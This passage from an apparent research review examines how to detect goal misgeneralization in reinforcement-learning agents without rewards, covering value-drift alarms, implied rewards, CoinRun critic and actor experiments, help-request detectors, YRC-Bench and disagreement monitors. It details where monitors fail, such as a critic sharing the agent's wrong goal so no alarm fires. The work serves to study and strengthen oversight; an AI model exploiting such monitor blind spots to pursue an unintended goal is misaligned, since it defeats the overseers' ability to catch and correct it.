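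In *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021) used trends in the value estimate to detect overfitting. They trained robots with conservative Q-learning, which counters overestimation by lowering the values of actions the critic rates highly while raising the values of logged actions. When training went on too long, the average value of the logged actions rose to a peak and then fell. They took this pattern as a sign of overfitting and proposed using the policy saved around the peak.

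The rule was tested on a real robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it, using a log of 200 attempts, 35% of which had succeeded. The rule selected the version saved after 50 rounds of training, which succeeded in 7 of 9 trials. The versions from rounds 75, 100 and 200 succeeded in 4, 4 and 2 trials, respectively. Nine trials per version is a small sample, but the decline is what would be expected from the value trend.

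Kumar and colleagues also compared the critic's possible error with the range of values a task allows. In a simulated task lasting 30 steps, temporal-difference errors between 1 and 2 implied value errors of 30 to 60, but the values of any two policies could differ by at most 30, so the critic was clearly too inaccurate. Using a larger policy network and changing the critic's training improved the result. On two tasks with another real robot, where training errors were also large, a larger policy network raised successes from 0 of 12 on each task to 9 of 12 on one and 8 of 12 on the other.

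These trends describe a critic that is still being trained on a fixed dataset. After deployment the critic is usually fixed, so its estimates change only when the situation does. The fall that Kumar and colleagues observed was caused by the penalty that conservative Q-learning applies during training. That penalty is no longer applied once training ends, so a falling value on a deployed robot needs a different explanation.

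### Later tests of offline policy selection

Off-policy evaluation methods have their own settings, such as network size and learning rate. In *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and Jiang (2021) called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because choosing those settings well would require another reliable evaluation. Their alternative compares candidate critics in pairs, and on Atari video games it sometimes needed only one-twentieth of the data that selection by fitted Q evaluation did. In *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020) found that the cautious practice of ranking policies by the lower end of a confidence interval did not always lead to better choices.

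Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) developed a simpler pairwise method in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* and tested it on a simulated hopping robot with varying gravity and noise. It performed more reliably than older methods, some of which failed badly when the true environment changed. The researchers also noted that fitted Q evaluation often diverges (its estimates never settle) when the policy comes from conservative Q-learning.

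*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) compared several such methods on a larger scale. Its broadest test covered 220 combinations of four simulated environments, five levels of data quality and eleven policies, with 60 candidate critics for each combination. The critics chosen by the newest methods misjudged a policy's value by about 0.6 of the difference in value between the best and worst policies in that environment, compared with 0.73 for critics chosen by squared temporal-difference error. Someone who knew that range could keep the error to at most 0.5 by always guessing its midpoint. The methods differed much more on the hopping robot, where the average error in the main group of tests was 1.78 units of total reward for the best new method and 6.75 for squared temporal-difference error.

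No method works everywhere, and *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) explains why. It proves that selecting the best policy is, in the worst case, as hard as estimating each policy's value. Without further assumptions, the number of logged episodes needed can grow in proportion to A^(H−1), where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps. For four actions and 20 steps, this factor is about 275 billion.

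The same researchers trained 90 policies on each of the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest and found that fitted Q evaluation ranked them poorly. In a further test on these games, neither it nor their own method, based on the Bellman error, consistently beat choosing at random. They also show that a critic can be badly wrong while the agent acts perfectly. If a critic's estimates are all exactly 100 times the best achievable values, its Bellman error is large, but an agent that picks the highest-rated action still chooses correctly because the order of the actions is unchanged.

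### The reward implied by the critic

All of these methods use logged rewards. The Bellman error includes the reward, and fitted Q evaluation needs the reward at every update, so a monitor cannot compute either one once rewards stop arriving.

It can still compute two terms of the Bellman equation. For the state value V(s), the equation reads V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]. Moving the last term to the left gives the reward that the critic's own estimates imply for a step:

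r̂ = V(s) − γV(s′).

This is the temporal-difference error without the true reward. If the critic is accurate, r̂ equals the true reward on average, though not on every step.

For example, a delivery robot might be trained with a reward of 10 for handing over a parcel and γ = 0.99. Twenty steps from the customer, the critic's estimate is 8.26. It rises to 8.35 and then 8.43 as the robot approaches, and the implied reward stays at zero. Then the robot turns a corner and reaches a locked door. The detour will take 60 steps, so the estimate drops to 5.53. The implied reward for that step is 8.43 − 0.99 × 5.53, or about 2.96, although the robot has delivered nothing.

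One such drop does not prove that the critic is wrong. An accurate critic's estimate already includes the chance of a locked door, so it falls when the robot meets one and rises slightly when the way is clear. If a drop with an implied reward of 3 happens on one trip in ten, the implied rewards at that corner on the other nine trips should average about −0.33. If the average implied reward stays positive over many trips on which the robot earned nothing at the corner, the critic's estimates are no longer accurate. Because this check needs many trips, it is better suited to detecting a lasting change than to stopping a single bad delivery.

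There is also a limit to what a whole trip can reveal. If each implied reward is discounted according to when it occurs, the terms in between cancel, and over T steps the total is

V(s₀) − γ^T V(s_T).

If the episode ends and the final value is counted as zero, the implied rewards add up to V(s₀), the critic's first prediction. The total is therefore the same whether the robot delivers the parcel or loses it on the way. Only the timing of the implied rewards differs, and interpreting it requires knowing whether a rewarded event took place at each of those moments. A log of completed handovers would provide that information, but it would effectively be a record of the reward.

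The cancellation problem also remains. If every estimate is 10 too high and the discount factor is 0.99, each implied reward is too high by only 10 − 0.99 × 10 = 0.1, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations.

### Value drift as a warning sign

A simpler method tracks the value estimate itself. Developers record the estimates from runs that went well and note the typical estimate at each stage of the task. During deployment, a program averages the latest few estimates to reduce noise and raises an alarm when the average falls too far below the typical one for that stage. This method needs no reward during deployment, but someone has to know which recorded runs went well.

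*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), which studies robots controlled by vision-language-action models, defines the false-positive rate as the share of successful runs in which the monitor's score crosses the threshold at any time before the task's time limit. This rate can be much higher than the rate per step. If each step independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of successful runs lasting 100 steps would contain at least one. Real estimates change gradually, so false alarms tend to cluster and affect fewer runs, but a threshold that rarely gives a false alarm on any one step can still give one in far too many runs.

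*Back on Track* (2026) monitors a robot's policy with a value function trained on the policy's own runs, and switches to a planner when the monitor detects that the robot has stopped making progress. Each situation scores −1 if the goal has been reached and +1 otherwise. Training works backward, taking the minimum of these scores rather than adding up rewards as ordinary methods do, so a low value means the policy is on course to reach the goal. Because the estimates are noisy, especially with little data, the monitor averages several networks, smooths the result over time and compares it with a threshold that changes during the task.

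A low value estimate can mean that the situation has changed. The robot at the locked door still has the right goal and may take the detour competently, and the critic correctly predicts a later delivery. An alarm here may be useful as a sign of difficulty, but it is not evidence of goal failure.

The critic may also have stopped working. A new camera or different lighting can change its estimates even when the task is no harder and the actor still performs well. An operator could test for this by slightly brightening a recorded image and checking whether the estimate changes, which it shouldn't, because the task is the same. It is more dangerous for the critic to overestimate the value of unfamiliar situations, because the estimate then stays high while the agent is failing and no alarm goes off.

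Value drift is least informative when the critic has learned the same wrong goal as the actor. In the five-by-five grid, the agent walked to the corner although the star had moved. For a critic that valued reaching the corner, the implied reward was zero for seven steps and 1 on arrival, the same pattern as in a successful run. If the critic had valued reaching the star instead, the first step to the right would have produced an implied reward of about 0.14, compared with the zero that was normal in training.

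The value function in *Back on Track* carries more information about intent than an ordinary critic's estimate of future reward, because its designers marked the goal states. But if every marked state showed a coin beside a wall, the network could learn to recognize the wall instead of the coin, and its value would look normal as the agent ran past the coin. Experiments are needed to determine what a trained critic has learned to value, and researchers have examined the CoinRun critic.

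## Game experiments: what agents with the wrong goal value and do

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) first reported that CoinRun agents run past displaced coins. The 2022 version added tests of the critic. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and compared its average value estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin's presence made no statistically significant difference at any stage.

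So the critic had learned to value the place where the coin was during training. On a level where the coin has been moved, the critic's value estimate should rise as the agent nears the far wall, much as it did in training, and should barely change when the agent passes the coin. An alarm triggered by falling value would therefore not go off.

The researchers also made attribution maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the value estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, and enemies and buzzsaws sometimes stood out too, so the coin may still have mattered a little. The maps were hard to interpret because buzzsaws, which the agent has to avoid, sometimes seemed to raise the value. The comparison of averages is more relevant to an alarm based on the value estimate, because the alarm depends on how much the estimate changes.

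Shah and colleagues tested the actor in a similar way, by training their own CoinRun agents and then making the coin invisible. The agents' average reward over 1,000 episodes was nearly the same as with a visible coin, so they had been collecting displaced coins only by chance. A developer with a simulator could run this test without reward by checking whether hiding the coin changes the agent's path, but would need to know that the coin is what to hide.

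More varied training reduces the problem. Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of training levels, and agents ignored it less often as the share rose. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* found that ordinary randomization of training levels still produced goal misgeneralization in grid worlds. Methods that pick levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score were more robust, though they did not always find the minimax regret policy.

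### When the actor and the critic disagree

When the end wall is solid, an agent that aims for the wall behaves the same as one that aims to keep going right. To tell these goals apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and passed through every time. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked at about the 35th step, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. An actor that sought the states with the highest estimated value would have stayed there or come back.

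The agent went past the wall all 114 times, so its true rate of stopping there is probably below 3%. The actor and the critic disagree even though they are small networks on top of one large shared network and so receive the same processed picture. But the agent never went beyond the wall in training, so no reward there could correct either of them. After training, the actor also chooses its moves without using the critic's output.

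A monitor could detect this conflict without any reward, because the estimate falls while the agent runs on. What the conflict means depends on what the designers wanted:

| Intended objective | Actor (keeps going right) | Critic (values the wall) |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the coin | wrong | wrong |
| Reach the wall | wrong | right |
| Go as far right as possible | right | wrong |

The monitor's readings are identical in all three rows. The implied-reward check would also detect the fall in value, but it couldn't distinguish the rows either.

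The conflict also appeared only because the researchers had changed the wall. On levels where the agent missed the coin and stopped at a solid wall, running right also raised the critic's estimate, so the agent's actions were consistent with the critic's estimates throughout the failure.

The check would be most useful if the critic had learned the intended goal and the actor had not. The critic's estimate would then drop as the agent left the coin behind, early enough for an operator to turn the agent around. Langosco and colleagues consider such a mismatch possible but give no example. Agents that take whichever action their critic rates highest cannot have this mismatch, because they have no separate actor.

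### The agents-and-devices test

Langosco and colleagues took their test of competence from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which proposes comparing two explanations of a recorded path.

The first explanation is that an agent with a goal produced the path. For each candidate goal, a program works out the best moves from every position. It assumes the agent takes one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Since ε is unknown, the program averages the path's probability over all values of ε from 0 to 1. It then averages over all the candidate goals to get p_agt.

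The second explanation is a device that reacts to what is in front of it. Its input is the type of square it faces and the direction of its last move, and it responds to each combination with fixed probabilities. Averaging over all such devices gives p_dev. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | path) = p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev).

On the five-by-five grid, an agent might walk four squares right and then four squares up to the top right corner. If the corner is its goal, all eight moves are best moves. Going up would have been equally good on each of the first four, so each of those contributes a factor of 1/2. Averaging over ε contributes a factor of 1/9. The product is 1/144, and spreading the weight over 25 candidate goals gives 1/3,600. A device could produce the same path by going straight until it meets a wall and then turning left. If it starts facing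 right, the average over devices is 1/2,800. The other 24 goals add little to p_agt, so the test slightly favors a device.

Short, simple routes are poor evidence of a goal. In a grid with corridors, a direct route to a balloon scored above 0.99 on a measure of whether a route was the work of an agent. A 66-step route also scored above 0.99, although 36 steps would have been enough, because few simple rules would have reached the balloon at all. Running in circles and following walls scored close to 0.

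Langosco and colleagues applied the test to four kinds of constructed paths. The middle columns below give the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | −ln p_agt | −ln p_dev | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to the old place (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
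| New starting point, mostly random moves (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to the new place (robust policy) | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The device explanation in the third row did no better than guessing, since choosing among four moves at random for 50 steps gives a value of 50 × ln 4, or about 69. The row's score therefore doesn't mean that a device explains the path well. The two middle columns would be more useful than the final probability to a monitor that used this test, because high values in both suggest that the system has stopped behaving in any orderly way.

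The calculation gives the misgeneralizing and the robust policy the same final score, but it also gives a probability for each candidate goal, which can help identify the behavioral objective. Orseau and colleagues tracked these probabilities along a route in a world with four balloons. One balloon soon became an unlikely target, but no single target stood out until the route had passed a corridor. A monitor could use these probabilities to detect that a robot is heading for the old location, though the detection might come late.

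An agent that changes goals partway through can also be misclassified as a device. One path in their experiments headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. When the calculation assumed a single fixed goal, −ln p_agt was 92.1, compared with 64.5 for a device, so the path looked like a device's. When it allowed occasional changes of goal, −ln p_agt fell to 30.3 and the path clearly looked like an agent's. Langosco and colleagues did not allow for such changes, so their version could misclassify a change of goal as incompetence.

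They also acknowledge that the test is hard to use outside small grids. Someone has to supply a list of possible goals with a weight for each, and the computation quickly becomes intractable as the environment grows.

### Penalties the agent could see

The agent that followed a misleading partner, described by Shah and colleagues, came from a project on imitation. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) built its three-dimensional game, described in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, in which the agent visits spheres in a hidden circular order. The first sphere always earns a point. After that, the agent gains a point for each correct sphere and loses one for each incorrect sphere. Either direction around the circle counts as correct, so with five spheres a random guess is right one time in 12. During training, an expert bot disappeared at random moments, which taught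 the agent to remember the route. The agent also had to predict the bot's position as an additional training task. It received no reward simply for following the bot.

Shah and colleagues ran the trained agent 100 times with each of several partners. With the misleading partner, the agent scored far worse than a random policy, which usually ends with 0 or 1 point because it seldom enters a sphere.

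A monitor that counted penalties could have stopped the run after two or three wrong spheres, because an agent that followed the expert in training would rarely have received several penalties in a row. Comparing the agent with its past behavior would probably have shown little, since it also followed a partner closely in training. Checking whether it moved efficiently would not have detected the problem either.

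Bhoopchand and colleagues found that training can teach an agent to use such feedback. In a simpler version of the game with four spheres and no obstacles, their agent first learned to follow the bot, then to remember its route, and finally to find the order by itself through trial and error. Shah and colleagues mention training with a wider range of partners as a remedy for the agent that failed, since following would then not always be the right choice.

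### Consistent preferences

Brown and Young's evidence that learned goals stay consistent comes from 298 agents trained in mazes of eight by eight squares. Twelve agents learned to reach one object, such as a red cross. Another 96 were copies of those twelve that then trained on a second object. The remaining 190 trained with a distracting object in the maze. Each agent received a reward of 1 for reaching its object and lost 0.1 for every other step.

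The 276 test pairs came from 24 combinations of color and shape, including a color and two shapes that the agents had never seen, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. The researchers calculated each object's score, V, with the Elo system from chess, in which

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

If object A scores 200 points higher than another object, the agent should choose A about 76% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Training had not required this consistency, since most agents had never had to choose between two objects that both differed from their target.

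A consistent agent may still have the wrong goal. If we reverse the sign of every score, we get an agent with the opposite preferences, and the reversed scores predict its choices just as well. The agents also learned different preferences from similar rewards. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red objects. Both were consistent, but if the designers wanted red objects, only the second agent had learned the right preference.

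The scores could still serve as a baseline for detecting changes in the agent's behavior. If an update changed which objects the agent preferred, new scores would show it.

### Predicting the wrong goal from training

A monitor that watches for conflicts between goals needs a list of the goals an agent may have learned. Brown and Young's model could help produce that list because it predicts preferences from the training history alone. It assigns a value to each feature, such as red or cross-shaped, and adds these to get an object's value. Simulated training on an object raises its features' values until their sum reaches a target, which was about 1.4 in the fitted model.

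Suppose all features start at 0 and are equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond gives 0.7 to red and 0.7 to diamond. If the agent then trains on a red cross, the object starts at 0.7 because it is red. Training adds the missing 0.7, split equally between the two features, so red rises to 1.05 and cross to only 0.35. The agent should now prefer a blue diamond to a blue cross, even though it trained on a cross most recently. In Brown and Young's full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect another. Crosses turned out to be by far the strongest feature, and black, the color of the walls, the weakest.

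The trained agents showed the same general pattern. Agents trained on a red diamond and then a red cross had a stronger preference for red, and a much weaker preference for crosses, than agents trained on the red cross alone. The model correctly predicted which object agents preferred in 87.71% of cases, compared with 77.28% for a version that used only the last training goal. Without the episodes in which an agent reached neither object, the figures were 79.03% and 71.69%. These percentages are for the agents used to fit the model, but its average error was almost as low on held-out agents. Earlier training is therefore a possible source of a wrong goal, even if a later stage was meant to replace it.

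Knowing how an agent was trained isn't always enough to tell which goal it learned, however. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a five-by-five maze. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in their random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the sequence of training levels. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem. Many preferred the line and others preferred the gem, and most agents in both groups still moved competently.

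The likely explanation is how the agents receive color. The network receives a picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent can find a yellow line through either channel, and training gives it no reason to prefer one. In a simpler version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for just over half of the variation in its choice between a red line and a yellow gem. So an apparent preference for color over shape may be a preference for one channel. This may also help explain why Langosco and colleagues' maze agents favored color, while Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape.

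Some preferences were very rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-500 case, a developer would need about 1,500 training runs. At 40 minutes each on one graphics processor, those runs would take 1,000 hours, even for a tiny maze. Testing the network that will be deployed is more practical than trying to learn everything its training might have produced. Brown and Young trained only one agent per training history, so their results don't show how much of the remaining error is due to the random seed.

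### From games to larger systems

Researchers can check how well an alarm detects goal failure in games where the reward is known, as they did in later CoinRun tests. They can also change a single feature, such as the coin's position or whether the wall is solid, and see which of the agent's outputs change. Records from ordinary deployment rarely allow this, because many things change at once on a street or in an office.

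The experiments provide little evidence about how common goal failure is. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce it. A detector's precision depends on that frequency, so a company can't use a good result on these games to predict what share of its alarms will be real.

Game designers also know which features might compete. Brown and Young could list every color and shape, and their model described networks with 4.8 million parameters using only ten internal variables. Nobody has a comparable list of features for a language model that handles emails or writes software. Ramanauskas and Şimşek add that it would be infeasible to retrain the largest models hundreds of times to look for rare preferences.

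The length of a test can also matter. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, agents collected apples while monsters chased them, and shields gave protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes, even after they had destroyed the monsters and no longer needed them. A 25-step test would usually have ended before this problem appeared. The agents' own success created the new situation, and the same could happen to a system meant to work for days.

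Goal misgeneralization also occurs in larger networks. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. When an expression contained no unknowns, the model still tended to ask a question first, such as what the value of 6 was. This mistake is obvious because the correct answer is simple arithmetic. But when an agent asks its user an extra question before booking a flight or deleting a file, the question may be a useless habit or a sensible precaution, and there is no hidden score with which to tell.

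## Game experiments: alarms from uncertainty, novelty and disagreement

Training cannot rule out rival goals when no level available before deployment distinguishes them from the intended goal. For such cases, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* refers readers to work on agents that ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in CoinRun. They believe theirs is the first study of asking for help under goal misgeneralization.

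### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh and colleagues trained two agents with the same method. The first trained on levels with the coin at the far right and learned the wrong goal of running right. The second trained on levels with the coin in random places and stood in for a human supervisor. The first agent then played levels with displaced coins, using 1,000 random seeds. A detector ran at every time step, and whenever it triggered a request for help, the second agent chose that one move. The researchers deducted nothing from the reward for help, and plotted average reward against the share of time steps with a request so that they could compare detectors at equal request rates.

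Five detectors measured how uncertain the agent was about its next action. The policy network computes a score for each action, called a logit (z), and converts the logits into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b).

The agent then draws its action at random from these probabilities. The detectors asked for help when

- the highest probability was low,
- the highest logit was low,
- the probability of the action drawn was low,
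- the logit of the action drawn was low, or
- the entropy, −Σ p(a) log p(a), was high.

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the actions. With four actions, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17, and four equal probabilities give 1.39. Logits contain some information that the probabilities don't, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of (2, 0, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10, 10) both give the first action a probability of 0.71, but the highest logit is 2 in the first case and 12 in the second.

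The researchers set the thresholds by recording each measure at every step on ordinary training levels and taking percentiles of the recorded values. If the threshold is the 20th percentile of the highest action probability, the agent asks for help on the 20% of training steps where it is least sure of its best action. On the levels with displaced coins, the rate of requests stayed very close to the chosen percentile. So the agent was about as uncertain overall as it had been in training, and an operator who only counted requests would not have noticed that the levels had changed.

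The agent collected more coins with any of the five detectors than without help, even when it asked very rarely, and the detectors did not differ significantly. But when Trinh and colleagues looked through the runs, they found that the agent asked for help most often at the far right wall and rarely when it came across the coin. They suggest that the agent realizes at the wall that there is no coin and that the level isn't ending. A simpler explanation is that training levels ended when the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so the policy never learned what to do there if the level continued. Under either explanation, the agent usually asks for help only after it has passed the coin.

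The researchers next tried to detect unusual observations directly with Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a neural network to map familiar inputs to points inside the smallest possible sphere. An input's anomaly score is the distance of its point from the center. They trained the network on observations from ordinary levels, so a coin in the middle of a level should have raised the score. One version took the raw picture as input, and the other took the agent's latent features, the outputs of the policy network's last layer before the logits.

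The latent version clearly did better than the uncertainty measures, but the raw version did only slightly better. This may be because the coin covers very few pixels compared with the backgrounds, ground and monsters, which all vary between levels anyway.

A rule that asked for help with a fixed probability at every step significantly outperformed all the uncertainty measures and did about as well as Deep-SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work because more of them come early in the level, before the agent has made a mistake. For example, if the agent spends ten steps within reach of the coin, a 20% chance of asking at each step gives the supervisor at least one move during that stretch 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of the time, while a detector that asks only at the wall gives the supervisor no moves near the coin. The latent version of Deep-SVDD also asked throughout the level,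 and the researchers found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin, so it may have succeeded for the same reason.

The improvement over no help is therefore poor evidence that the detectors recognized the problem. An agent collects more coins with a competent supervisor's help even if it asks at random moments, and a score based on coins can't separate the effect of the requests' timing from the effect of the help's quality. The score also doesn't show how a detector would perform if an alarm only stopped the agent.

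### Why the coin raised no alarm

To test how well a request rule could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two comparison policies directly on levels with displaced coins, with access to the reward and the supervisor. A real monitor would have neither. At each step, these policies chose between the first agent's move and the supervisor's. One took the raw image as input, and the other took the first agent's latent features. Both did far better than every other method and also outperformed the supervisor playing alone.

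They differed in when they asked for help:

| Input of the comparison policy | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw picture | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| Agent's latent features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy given the raw image requested help only when the coin was present. The one given the latent features requested help more than twice as often when the coin was absent, and tended to do so near ledges. Many of the displaced coins lay on ledges, so having the supervisor handle the jumps there was a good strategy even without information about the coin.

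Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation does not capture the coin. They argue that this is because training preserves only what helps to earn reward, and in training the coin's position added nothing to what the agent could learn from the wall. If so, a detector that uses only these features cannot respond to a displaced coin. The uncertainty measures have the same limitation, because the policy computes its logits from the same features.

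The evidence for this conclusion is indirect. The comparison policy made no use of information about the coin in the latent features, but that information may have been there in a form that was hard to extract, or in an earlier layer. Training a classifier to tell from the features whether a coin is on the screen would be a more direct test, but Trinh and colleagues don't report one. Their conclusion does fit the earlier findings that hiding the coin barely changes an agent's reward and that the critic assigns the coin no detectable value.

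### A broader benchmark

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments in a benchmark called YRC-Bench. In YRC, short for "yield and request control", a novice agent decides at each step whether to act or let an expert act. The novice is tested on different tasks from those it trained on, and it never interacts with the expert during training.

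Unlike the CoinRun study, the benchmark subtracts a penalty for each step under the expert's control. The penalty is α times the average reward per step that the expert earns alone. If the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, that average is 0.1, and with α = 0.5 an episode with 20 steps of help loses 1 point. The final score combines results for several values of α between 0 and 1, because users differ in how much an expert's time costs them.

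Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies. The most successful method came first in only 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a probability tuned beforehand, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Measures computed from the logits significantly outperformed Deep-SVDD in 10 of the 19, although Deep-SVDD had done better in the CoinRun study. So a developer can't assume that the best detector in one game will be the best in another.

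Tuning a detector is difficult when neither the expert nor the test tasks are available. Danesh and colleagues instead tuned detectors on the training tasks, using the novice as the expert and a less trained copy of the novice as the novice. Methods tuned this way ranked first in 14 of the 19 environments. However, making the copy similarly weak requires knowing how well the novice performs on the test tasks, which someone monitoring an agent without reward doesn't know. The researchers also left out environments where they could not match the two levels of performance closely enough.

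The main weakness of the existing methods was their simple rule, which compares a single number with a threshold. Tuning the detectors under the true test conditions instead of the rehearsal improved results very little, except in Bossfight and CoinRun. Replacing them with neural networks trained on the test tasks, as in the CoinRun comparison, brought large improvements in 10 environments. Among these networks, those that received the raw observations did better in 15 of the 19 environments than those that received only the novice's features or action probabilities.

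Most of the benchmark, though, concerns capability failure. The environments changed between training and testing as follows:

| Group | Environments | Change in testing | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid (small grid worlds) | 3 | Larger grids, longer routes, a wider lava gap | Capability failure |
| Procgen (video games, including CoinRun) | 11 | Hard levels instead of easy ones | Capability failure |
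| CLIPort (simulated robot arm that follows instructions) | 5 | New object shapes and colors | Unclear |

Danesh and colleagues describe their CoinRun test levels as harder than the training levels but do not mention moving the coin. Of their other environments, the grid world DistShift is the most likely to teach a wrong goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses it as an example of goal misgeneralization because the goal is always in the top right corner in training and the lava never moves. The researchers trained a policy as a decision tree, which a person can read, and found that it solved the training level without having learned the general task. They then built test levels with the goal and the lava in new places. The YRC-Bench test version of DistShift is instead a larger grid with longer routes, and Danesh and colleagues do not mention moving the goal,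 so an agent that heads for the corner could still succeed.

The robot tasks could also involve a wrong goal. A robot might skillfully put a block in the wrong bowl when the colors are new, but the benchmark's scores don't distinguish that mistake from a failed grasp.

This reading fits the cases where simple detectors worked well. The detectors came close to the policies trained on the test tasks in LavaGap, where a misstep into lava ends the attempt, in DoorKey, where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door, and in the climbing game Climber. In LavaGap, according to Danesh and colleagues, confident navigation is easy to tell apart from uncertainty at the edge of the lava. An agent that runs confidently past a coin doesn't produce that contrast. On the robot tasks, the detectors lagged well behind the policies trained on the test tasks. In the closest case, packing pairs of objects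 into boxes, the best detector scored 0.73 and the weakest of those policies scored 0.83.

### Learning several goals from the same rewards

The detectors so far take a finished agent and look for signs of trouble. Disagreement methods make use of the ambiguity in the training data. Instead of leaving it to chance which goal the agent learns, a developer can learn several and see where they conflict. For goals, the procedure is:

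1. Record situations from training, together with their rewards.
2. Collect situations from deployment, without rewards.
3. Train two or more reward models that all match the recorded rewards but differ as much as possible on the deployment situations.
4. Raise an alarm when the models call for different behavior.
5. Ask a person which model matches the intended objective.

The second step shows which of the many reward models that fit the training data make different predictions in practice. DivDis, a common technique for the third step, gives a single network several outputs and penalizes mutual information between their predictions on the unlabeled data, so that knowing one prediction reveals little about another.

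Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to displaced coins in *CoinRun*, using ACE, a proprietary algorithm whose workings they do not disclose. Their reward models learned from pairs of consecutive images, with a gray bar that encoded the agent's action. The agent then explored 50 levels with displaced coins, mostly moving right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each, without any rewards. ACE produced two reward models from these data, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

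The researchers tried two ways of using the two reward models. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two rewards and so tried to achieve both goals. In the other version, a person could look at two images, each typical of a high score under one of the models, and pick the one that showed success, which gives one bit of information about the designers' intention. The agent then trained on the new levels for another 100,000 steps, using the chosen model's reward.

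The tests used 50,000 levels with displaced coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice of moving right, jumping right or moving down and right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent, no human choice | 65.42% |
| Agent trained on the chosen reward model | 71.70% |

The first row shows how easy it is to pick up a coin by accident. The standard agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points over the simple rule may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. The agent trained on the chosen model led by 16.20 points, and in one level it went back for a coin that the standard agent had left behind. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how well an agent trained on these levels with the true reward would have done, so it's unclear how many misses came from a poor reward model and how many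 from a lack of skill.

The experiment measured coins collected and did not test an alarm, but the two reward models could provide one. An alarm that compares their predicted rewards would go off only when an agent that has jumped over the coin reaches the far wall, where one model predicts a reward and the other does not. An earlier alarm would have to compare the best moves for each goal, which differ as soon as the coin is behind the agent. That comparison requires a separate policy for each goal.

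Such an alarm would also go off for an agent that had learned to collect the coin, so at first it shows only that the designers' intention needs clarifying. Once a person has chosen a reward model, the monitor can compare the agent's behavior with the chosen goal, and an alarm then points to goal failure. This works only if one of the models matches what the designers wanted. If ACE's two models had been based on the wall and a feature of the background, both would have been wrong, and the person's most useful answer would have been to reject them.

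### Disagreement monitors for classifiers

Researchers have studied disagreement alarms most thoroughly for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A hospital might use one to predict which patients will die within two weeks. The correct answers arrive late or never, and new kinds of patients do not always make the predictions worse. The alarm should therefore go off only when a change makes the predictions worse.

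*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) introduces a monitor called Detectron. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Detectron trains new classifiers to agree with the training labels but contradict the deployed classifier on a small batch of new inputs. If they can easily do both, the training data don't determine the right answers for the new inputs, and the deployed classifier's answers are largely guesswork.

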